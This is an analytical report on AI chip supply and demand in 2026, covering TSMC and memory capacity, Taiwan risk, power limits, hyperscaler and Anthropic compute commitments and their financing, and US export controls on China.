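TSMC has good reason to worry about building too much. It would be left with plants worth tens of billions of dollars and not enough orders, whereas much of the harm from building too little falls on its customers, who lose sales and do research more slowly. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several AI companies can each sincerely expect to win the same market, so TSMC would build too much if it met all their forecasts. CNAS reports that TSMC also keeps some capacity for Apple at lower prices because Apple's demand is more reliable.

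Some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. This would shift part of the risk to those customers, but it wouldn't speed up construction much.

### What the companies are building

TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, up from the $52 billion to $56 billion it planned in January. In October it kept that budget while raising its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026)). Analysts' forecasts of its investment in 2027 average $75 billion (Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026)).

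About 70 to 80% of the 2026 budget is for advanced processes. TSMC doesn't usually add capacity to an old node once it has reached its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nanometres:

| New 3-nanometre plant | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second plant) | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (a further plant) | first half of 2028 |
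| Japan (second plant) | 2028 |

Until these open, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and running its lines above their planned capacity. It also expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, which should move some phone chip production off the 3-nanometre lines.

SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and it will invest much more in 2027, partly to start up its first plant in Yongin. To avoid a glut, it will build the shells of new plants early but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Long-term contracts with 14 customers already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026) sees a break with the industry's boom-and-bust pattern, at least for now, in *SK Hynix's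 record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*. Long contracts may make a crash less likely, but they haven't yet been tested in one.

Samsung has been gaining on SK Hynix in HBM, and the brokerage Bernstein estimates that Samsung had higher HBM sales in the third quarter. In November 2025 Samsung decided to go ahead with P5, another large plant at Pyeongtaek, which it expects to open in 2028. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new plant in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and that its New York site would not add supply until about 2030. These dates fit SK Hynix's forecast of a long shortage, although memory makers have an interest in telling customers that supplies will stay tight.

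### Could Intel or Samsung be a second foundry?

Samsung and Intel are taking some work from TSMC's overloaded plants. Samsung has won contracts for two Tesla AI chips, which TSMC will also make, and has begun to supply Nvidia's data-centre business. Intel's best opportunity is in packaging. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium use its EMIB packaging technology to different degrees, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he welcomes this because every chip Intel packages still needs wafers, usually from TSMC.

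Moving wafer production to another manufacturer is much harder. A design made for one company's process won't work on another's without major changes, and Wei says a customer needs about five years to learn a new process, test it and reach high volume. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but even half that time would be too long to help in 2027. Any new plant also needs EUV machines from ASML, which expects to be short of them until at least 2028. TSMC, Intel and Samsung are all competing for them.

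Tesla and SpaceX plan to build their own chip plants, called Terafab. In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use that capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the plant. If they agree, Terafab, the most ambitious attempt to add a new chipmaker, would increase TSMC's output instead.

For these reasons, a second foundry could ease the shortage later in the decade, but it can't replace TSMC if something disrupts production in Taiwan in the next few years.

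### The risk to Taiwan

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan. China claims the island and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. A Chinese blockade would keep chips from leaving and cut off supplies the plants need. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, and in 2025 its gas importers had to hold only about 11 days' supply. When an analyst asked TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, about electricity for AI in January 2026, he said his first worry was the supply in Taiwan (StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

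Memory production would suffer too. Micron has some of its largest DRAM plants in Taiwan. TSMC makes the bottom die of SK Hynix's HBM4 stacks, so South Korea's factories could lose part of their supply chain even if their own ports stayed open.

The chips already in data centres would keep working, so AI services wouldn't stop, but the world's stock of AI chips would grow more slowly or not at all. In the earlier projection, that stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 136 million a year later. If no new chips arrived during 2027, it would stay at 53 million, 39% of the projected level. This is an upper limit on the loss, because Arizona and China's own plants would still produce some chips and some finished chips would already be abroad.

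A war could do far more lasting harm than a blockade. Factories might reopen within months of a blockade ending, but if fighting destroyed them, rebuilding would take years and need hundreds of specialised machines. Many of the engineers who know how to run the factories live in Taiwan.

TSMC's plants in Arizona could replace only a small part of this. The first one makes 4-nanometre chips, so it can produce dies for Blackwell but not for Rubin. Producing Rubin dies in Arizona will require the second plant, due in late 2027. Many of the finished wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging until more packaging plants open in the United States.

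In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion and at least four plants to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion, but it gave no firm schedule. Under the earlier $165 billion plan, it expected Arizona to eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below. The larger budget could raise that share, although TSMC is also building 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. Plants abroad cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the coming years.

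### Electricity and data centres

Even if AI companies could get all the chips they wanted, they would need somewhere with enough power to run them. A year of Rubin shipments at the early December rate would total at least 864,000 chips, which would draw 1.6 to 2 gigawatts depending on their power setting. CPUs, networking, cooling and other companies' chips would add to that demand.

In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern. OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips, and in March one of them specified memory. The main limit varies between companies because some secured sites early and others secured chips. The two limits also affect each other, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then see less demand and build less.

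Chips lose value while they sit unused. Suppose a company pays $4 billion for 100,000 accelerators and its data centre opens six months late. At the recent pace of improvement, the same computing power would cost about 18% less by then, so the company loses more than $700 million in value and half a year of use.

TSMC has a lot to lose if chips pile up, because customers with unused stock stop ordering. It has sent teams to check construction and power at data centres in the United States, and in October it said the results were good. By its assessment, demand still exceeded supply after accounting for power and customers' finances. This supports the view that chips were the tighter limit in late 2026, although TSMC was also trying to reassure investors at the time.

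Electricity supply may barely keep up with the supply of chips in 2027. SK Hynix expects the electricity capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double. If computing per watt also improves by about 28%, the rate between the H100 and Rubin on 8-bit numbers, these companies could run roughly 2.6 times as much computing power as in 2026. The stock of chips would grow by almost exactly the same factor in the earlier projection, so there is little room for delays. Securing capacity is also easier than bringing it into use, because the chips can't run until the grid connection, the building and the cooling are all ready.

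## How chip purchases are contracted and paid for

Chipmakers and memory makers can keep expanding only if their customers keep paying. Most of the money comes from a few hyperscalers, which pay from profits and, increasingly, from debt. AI developers mostly rent chips, and they have promised to pay far more in future years than they currently earn.

### What the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment (capital expenditure), according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). This is nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion.

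| | Budget for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. Their budgets leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, so spending may level off for a while. Microsoft cut its budget by $5 billion in October, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

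Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were $60 billion in almost the same quarter, equal to about 29% of the four companies' spending. The rest went to custom chips, memory, buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

The companies used to pay for nearly all of this from their own profits. They now also borrow more and sell shares, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Google announced plans to raise $80 billion, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June. Five companies, including Oracle, have promised to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, leases and energy in future years, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion of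 that.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Outsiders seldom see the contracts under which AI developers rent computing power. Anthropic had to disclose the main terms of its contracts on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The first version of the filing left the total commitments blank, and Mowshowitz (2026) estimated them at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An amendment a week later put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About half of the commitments for computing power are linked to TPUs, according to the analyst's estimate mentioned earlier.

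Anthropic's computing costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would take about 50 years to spend $895.4 billion. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for research and training.

The three largest cloud companies account for $276.2 billion of the total. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) sets out the terms:

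| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

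Other commitments, worth about $213.8 billion, are easier to escape, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). They either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or come with a right to cancel. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76% of the total, that Anthropic must pay if its suppliers deliver. The share was similar in the first version of the filing, where 70% of the $630 billion in seven contracts was non-cancellable, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

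Contract lengths vary widely. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom run for five years, while some of its agreements for power and data centres run for 20, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic says it tries to secure buildings early and put off the larger commitment to chips. Since chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, by Tully's figure, this lets Anthropic decide on much of the spending later. With the 20-year agreements, it could still be paying for a power plant after several generations of chips have been replaced.

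### How much revenue the commitments presume

Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the twelve months to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. Computing costs were 58% of that revenue. To keep the share at 58%, Anthropic would need revenue of about $120 billion in the twelve months to September 2027.

Cape Fear Advisors projects revenue for the same period under two scenarios. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it will total about $194 billion, and the payments will take 36% of it. If revenue grows more slowly, it will total about $82 billion, and the payments will take 85%.

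Anthropic's revenue would have to grow much more to cover the later years. If Anthropic had to pay the remaining $826 billion evenly over seven years, it would owe $118 billion a year. For that to equal 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $203 billion a year in revenue, three times the current rate. The actual payments won't be even, and the $826 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports.

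Anthropic's customers have promised very little in return. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most pay by use and can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

But Anthropic has also paid heavily for having too little capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than long-term capacity. That spending was a main reason for its $567 million operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover the next year's payments twice.

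### Who pays for the chips before they earn anything

A chip designer wants its money when the chips ship, but a developer that rents them pays over several years. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion deal to cover this gap for Anthropic, according to Bulusu's *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic’s compute usage* (2026). A new company, set up only for this purpose, will own Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) reports that the first deliveries are expected in 2027. The arrangement pays Broadcom early and leaves the investors dependent on Anthropic's rent.

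Suppliers sometimes take on part of this risk. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an earlier company of this kind has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could both lose a large customer and owe money to that customer's lenders.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent as notes, or promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). On those terms, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years.

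### When a supplier funds its customer

AMD pays some of its customers in shares. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion. Meta has a similar agreement.

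The shares amount to a discount on the chips. If a customer spends $10 billion on chips and earns shares worth $2 billion, its net cost is $8 billion, and AMD's other shareholders bear the difference because each now owns a smaller part of the company. US accounting rules require AMD to deduct the shares from its revenue, but at their value on the grant date, which can be far below their later value.

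Nvidia invests cash in its customers, as in its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Rijo reports that Google has also promised Anthropic money and can make $30 billion of it conditional on Anthropic's revenue.

Critics say a chipmaker inflates demand when it invests in a developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports sales, though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. Investors may take the sales as a sign of strong demand and push up both companies' shares, which makes the next investment easier. Around 2000, the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent money to young phone and internet companies that bought their equipment, and lost heavily when many of those companies failed.

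Chipmakers defend financing their customers by arguing that the demand exists anyway and the customers only lack cash when they need the chips. Anthropic's accounts support this so far. Mowshowitz calculates that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised from suppliers and other investors. Its customers' payments have covered most of its costs. Nvidia's commitments to its customers, about $150 billion, also equal only about four months of its sales.

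The criticism applies more strongly to future purchases. Anthropic's current revenue couldn't support the payments it has promised for the 2030s, and Broadcom's notes and guarantees let the company order more chips than lenders might otherwise finance. OpenAI is harder to judge than Anthropic because it has postponed its share offering and hasn't had to publish a similar filing.

### How long a chip lasts in the accounts

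A company that buys a chip spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. If a $30,000 chip earns $12,000 a year in rent, and electricity and other running costs are $3,000 a year, the company makes $9,000 a year before depreciation.

| Yearly profit after depreciation | Years 1 to 3 | Years 4 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written off over three years ($10,000 a year) | −$1,000 | $9,000 | $24,000 |
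| Written off over six years ($5,000 a year) | $4,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |

The depreciation schedule doesn't change the cash flow. If the chip turns out to be worthless after three years, its owner has lost $3,000 on it overall. But a company using a six-year schedule will have reported $12,000 in profit by then, and must write off the remaining $15,000 at once.

For companies that together buy $500 billion of chips and servers in a year, the choice between depreciating them over three years or six changes yearly profit by about $83 billion. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused hyperscalers of inflating their profits with long depreciation schedules, since new chips arrive every two or three years. In 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate of the useful life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years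 to five.

Rents so far suggest that three years is too short, since the H100 was still expensive to rent in its fourth year. But a shortage can make almost any chip worth keeping. In a normal market, recent progress in chips would imply that rents fall by roughly a third each year. At that rate, the rent in the example wouldn't cover the running costs by the fifth year, and the chip would have earned about $17,000, little more than half its price.

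### Two readings of the autumn fall in chip shares

24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. Fears about spending had helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 by the end of October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. InternetUA reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in value after its quarterly results, its largest fall ever.

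Some investors saw signs that companies were building too much. Growth was slowing in the businesses that pay for the chips. Amazon's advertising revenue grew by 11%, the least since it began publishing the figure in 2022. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue. On 25 October, Elon Musk wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. Musk's company SpaceX rents out computing power and would gain if smaller cloud companies couldn't build.

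Others saw only a change in what investors would pay for the same business. A share's price reflects profits expected many years ahead, so it can move a lot even when nobody has cancelled an order. In a standard formula, a company is worth its yearly profit divided by the gap between the return investors want and the growth they expect. If they want a 10% return and expect 6% growth, the company is worth 25 times its yearly profit. If they expect 5% growth instead, it is worth 20 times, a fall of 20%. Nvidia's shares also fell because its chief executive resigned.

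Orders held up. The hyperscalers' spending reached a record, revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud grew by 48%, and SK Hynix said it was sold out through 2029. Anthropic's IPO is better evidence because it took place during the fall, at what Barmann (2026) called "just about the worst time" for the industry in recent memory. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) increased the offering to 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion before fees.

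The second reading therefore fits the evidence better for 2027. The evidence for it is weaker for later years, because companies signed most of the orders before share prices fell, and a supplier can be sold out until its customers run out of money. The share sale shows that the strongest AI developers could still raise money in November. Smaller cloud companies may not be able to, and much of the conditional $213.8 billion depends on suppliers like them.

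### How a cut in spending would reach the chipmakers

Chip rents would fall first. SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end them on 90 days' notice. If they ended, the chips would still exist, so the immediate effect would be cheaper computing power for other customers.

Anthropic arranges its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. If other buyers do the same, a freeze on new contracts in December 2026 would reduce deliveries of new chips mainly between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. Buyers would drop conditional contracts first, but Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion in its conditional contracts before October 2027. Nvidia's long-term supply commitments would also keep factories busy for some time after orders for its chips weakened.

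If customers had less to spend on chips, chipmakers with high margins could cut their prices. If Nvidia cut the price of a chip with a 75% gross margin by a quarter, its margin on that chip would still be 67%, and customers with a quarter less to spend could buy just as many. Chip design at the largest companies would also be fairly safe. If Nvidia's revenue halved and its gross margin stayed the same, its gross profit would still be more than four times its current operating expenses. Start-ups that need new investors to fund their next chip would be in trouble much sooner.

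The effects would last longest at the factories. TSMC and the memory makers would probably delay new plants if orders fell. Because plants take so long to build, a cut in investment in 2027 would mean fewer chips from about 2029 to 2031, even if demand had recovered by then.

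## China's chipmakers and the effect of export controls

Chinese AI developers have plenty of money for chips, but since October 2022 the US government has limited which ones they can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, yet their best models were only months behind the American ones. The companies used chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, weakened or smuggled Nvidia chips, and computing power rented abroad. A US rule of 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals and may slow Chinese AI more than the earlier controls did.

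### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export powerful AI chips to China. It measures them by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. Most chips have the same TPP at 8 bits because they run twice as fast. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts, so Rubin's TPP is 140,000. Since late 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed an export licence. Lower limits apply to chips that fit a lot of performance into a small area, because a designer could otherwise split one powerful chip into several weaker ones.

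BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it nearly always refuses them. It decides applications for some chips case by case. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American software or machines, which includes almost every advanced chip. TSMC therefore can't legally make advanced accelerators for Huawei.

The controls on HBM and chipmaking machines are meant to keep China from easily building its own substitutes. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), a December 2024 rule on such machines aims to keep US technology out of China's production of advanced chips, which have important military uses.

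Military and intelligence concerns have been the main official reason for the controls from the start. In 2022 BIS said that AI could speed up military planning and help with electronic warfare, signals intelligence (intercepting communications) and mass surveillance. CNAS adds that exported chips can help China's armed forces without reaching them, because in a country short of computing power, each extra chip for a shopping site frees another for military work. There is little public evidence of how many chips the Chinese military uses, so outsiders can't easily test how much this matters.

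### Four years of moving limits

| Date | Change in US policy | Main Nvidia chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that exceed limits on both speed and links to other chips | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Limits on speed and density, whatever the links | H20, with much less arithmetic |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more chipmaking machines | H20 |
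| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | None of this class |
| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H200, with conditions |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access abroad | H200, with conditions |

Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within each limit. The H800 had the H100's arithmetic speed, but its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores to manage communication.

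The H20 had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, and its TPP of about 2,370 was just under a limit of 2,400. But its memory bandwidth was higher, at 4 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35. In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model with one user, an H20 could produce up to 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for an H100. The 2023 limits therefore hindered training much more than they hindered text generation.

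The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds bandwidth to the licensing criteria, allowing case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,800 and bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, but Blackwell's TPP of 40,000 or more is over the limit. The exporter must certify that no American customer will have to wait longer as a result, and sales of the chip to China can't exceed half its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the sales carry a 25% tariff.

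Chinese companies' lack of Nvidia chips is partly Beijing's doing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there were any. That September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic chips. By March 2026, according to CNAS, uncertainty over the rules had stalled sales of Nvidia's H200.

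### Closing the rental route

For years, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that they couldn't import. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing terms for chip exports worldwide. Some exporters took this to mean that they could sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad without a licence. On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security said that such sales had required one since 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the number of chips shipped in the meantime was not publicly known, and that data centres could keep using them.

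The rule of 19 November goes further because it covers chips that companies based in China use but don't own. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers controlled chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China. The rule counts linked data centres as one.

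On the specifications given earlier, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s, 300 GB200s or 86 Rubin chips. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs comes to 10 million TPP, so a Chinese customer could rent one rack without triggering the rule, but not two. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which would be nearly eight times the limit.

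Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although sales to qualifying American companies there are exempt. BIS suggests some earlier rental arrangements were already illegal, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

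Congress was close to adding three more measures in December. The House's final version of the annual defence bill contains all of them, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026):

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require ways of checking where exported chips are.
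- **The MATCH Act** would tighten controls on chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

Nvidia helped get a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's defence bill. It lobbied again in 2026, together with AMD (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). This time the inquiries into chip smuggling weakened its position.

### What Huawei can build

Huawei designs China's best-known accelerators, the Ascend series. The Ascend 910C has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, and does about 0.78 PFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, roughly 80% of an H100. Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them, and its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips. The table compares CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimated the CloudMatrix figures and both systems' power draw in April 2025.

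| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit PFLOP/s per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| 16-bit PFLOP/s, whole system | 300 | 180 |
| HBM, whole system | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Memory bandwidth, whole system | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power draw | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| 16-bit PFLOP/s per kilowatt | 0.54 | 1.24 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system is two-thirds faster than Nvidia's GB200 rack, but it needs more than five times as many chips and almost four times as much power. To match the 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s, a developer would need about 184 megawatts of power with CloudMatrix systems or 80 megawatts with GB200 racks. China has been adding power plants quickly, so the extra electricity is probably easier to find than the 87,000 extra chips CloudMatrix would require.

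The gap has widened since then. A Rubin rack does 288 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, nearly as much as CloudMatrix, with less than a fifth as many chips. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950 for 2026, with 1 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, compared with 17.5 for Rubin. By the US measure, the 950 scores 8,000, lower than the 910C's 12,500. Huawei may have chosen a smaller design because it can't get enough large dies. It again planned to make up for slower chips by using more of them, with up to 8,192 in one system.

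Software is another weakness. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. It kept using Huawei's for inference, which is much less demanding.

### Wafers and memory

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the dies for Huawei and for Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips. Without EUV machines, it has to use the previous type, which can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. For lines 40 nanometres apart, SMIC prints every other line, then shifts the pattern slightly and prints the ones in between. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips this way for several years, but the method takes more machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin a die.

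Low yields make the shortage of machines worse. Suppose a wafer has room for 80 large dies. If 40% of them work, as the Financial Times reported for the 910C in early 2025, a wafer provides 32 working dies, enough for 16 of Huawei's two-die chips. At a yield of 20%, which Bloomberg reported for Cambricon's best chips in December 2025, a wafer provides only 16 working dies.

Huawei obtained dies made by TSMC until late 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for intermediaries that concealed who the customer was, enough for a million of Huawei's 910C chips. BIS now tells foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is controlled, and the November rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise.

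HBM may be the tighter limit. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks just before the controls took effect, enough for about 875,000 910Cs. Once those run out, Huawei has to rely on domestic memory, mainly from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that's enough for only 250,000 910Cs. Huawei has also announced its own HBM, but its output is hard to estimate.

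Estimates of China's total output vary a lot for this reason:

| | Estimate or plan | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2025 | at most 200,000 chips | US Commerce Department official, June 2025 |
| Huawei, 2025 | about 800,000 chips | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 600,000 of the 910C, and up to 1.6 million dies in all | Bloomberg, September 2025 |
| Cambricon, 2026 | 500,000 chips | Bloomberg, December 2025 |

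The two figures for 2025 differ partly because the official described what Huawei could produce, while SemiAnalysis included chips built from stockpiled TSMC dies and Korean memory. The figures for 2026 are plans, and actual output could be very different.

If memory limits Huawei to 250,000 910Cs in 2026, its output would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If it can use all 1.6 million dies, it would make 800,000 910Cs, or 600,000 H100-equivalents. In the earlier projection, the world would buy about 33 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share would be between 0.6% and 2%. Even if these estimates are three times too low, China couldn't soon replace the American chips it is missing.

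### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers typically order servers through a company in Southeast Asia and send them on to China. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. By comparison, Chinese companies legally held about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Smuggling probably added a substantial amount, but the true figure could be several times higher or lower than estimated.

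Renting chips is at least as important as smuggling them for the leading Chinese developers. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion on computing power abroad that year. If it all went on hardware, this would buy 136,000 to 170,000 GPUs at $40,000 to $50,000 each, including servers. Developers who rent can use chips in a well-run data centre with proper support, while buyers of smuggled chips can't easily get repairs from Nvidia.

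After the November rule, data centres in Asia began approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reported. The price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but fears about AI spending were also growing in those weeks.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. It became famous in November 2026 because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The US government began investigating the company in 2024. In 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected one of its sites and interviewed Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale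 list in June 2025. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and their inquiries continue. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

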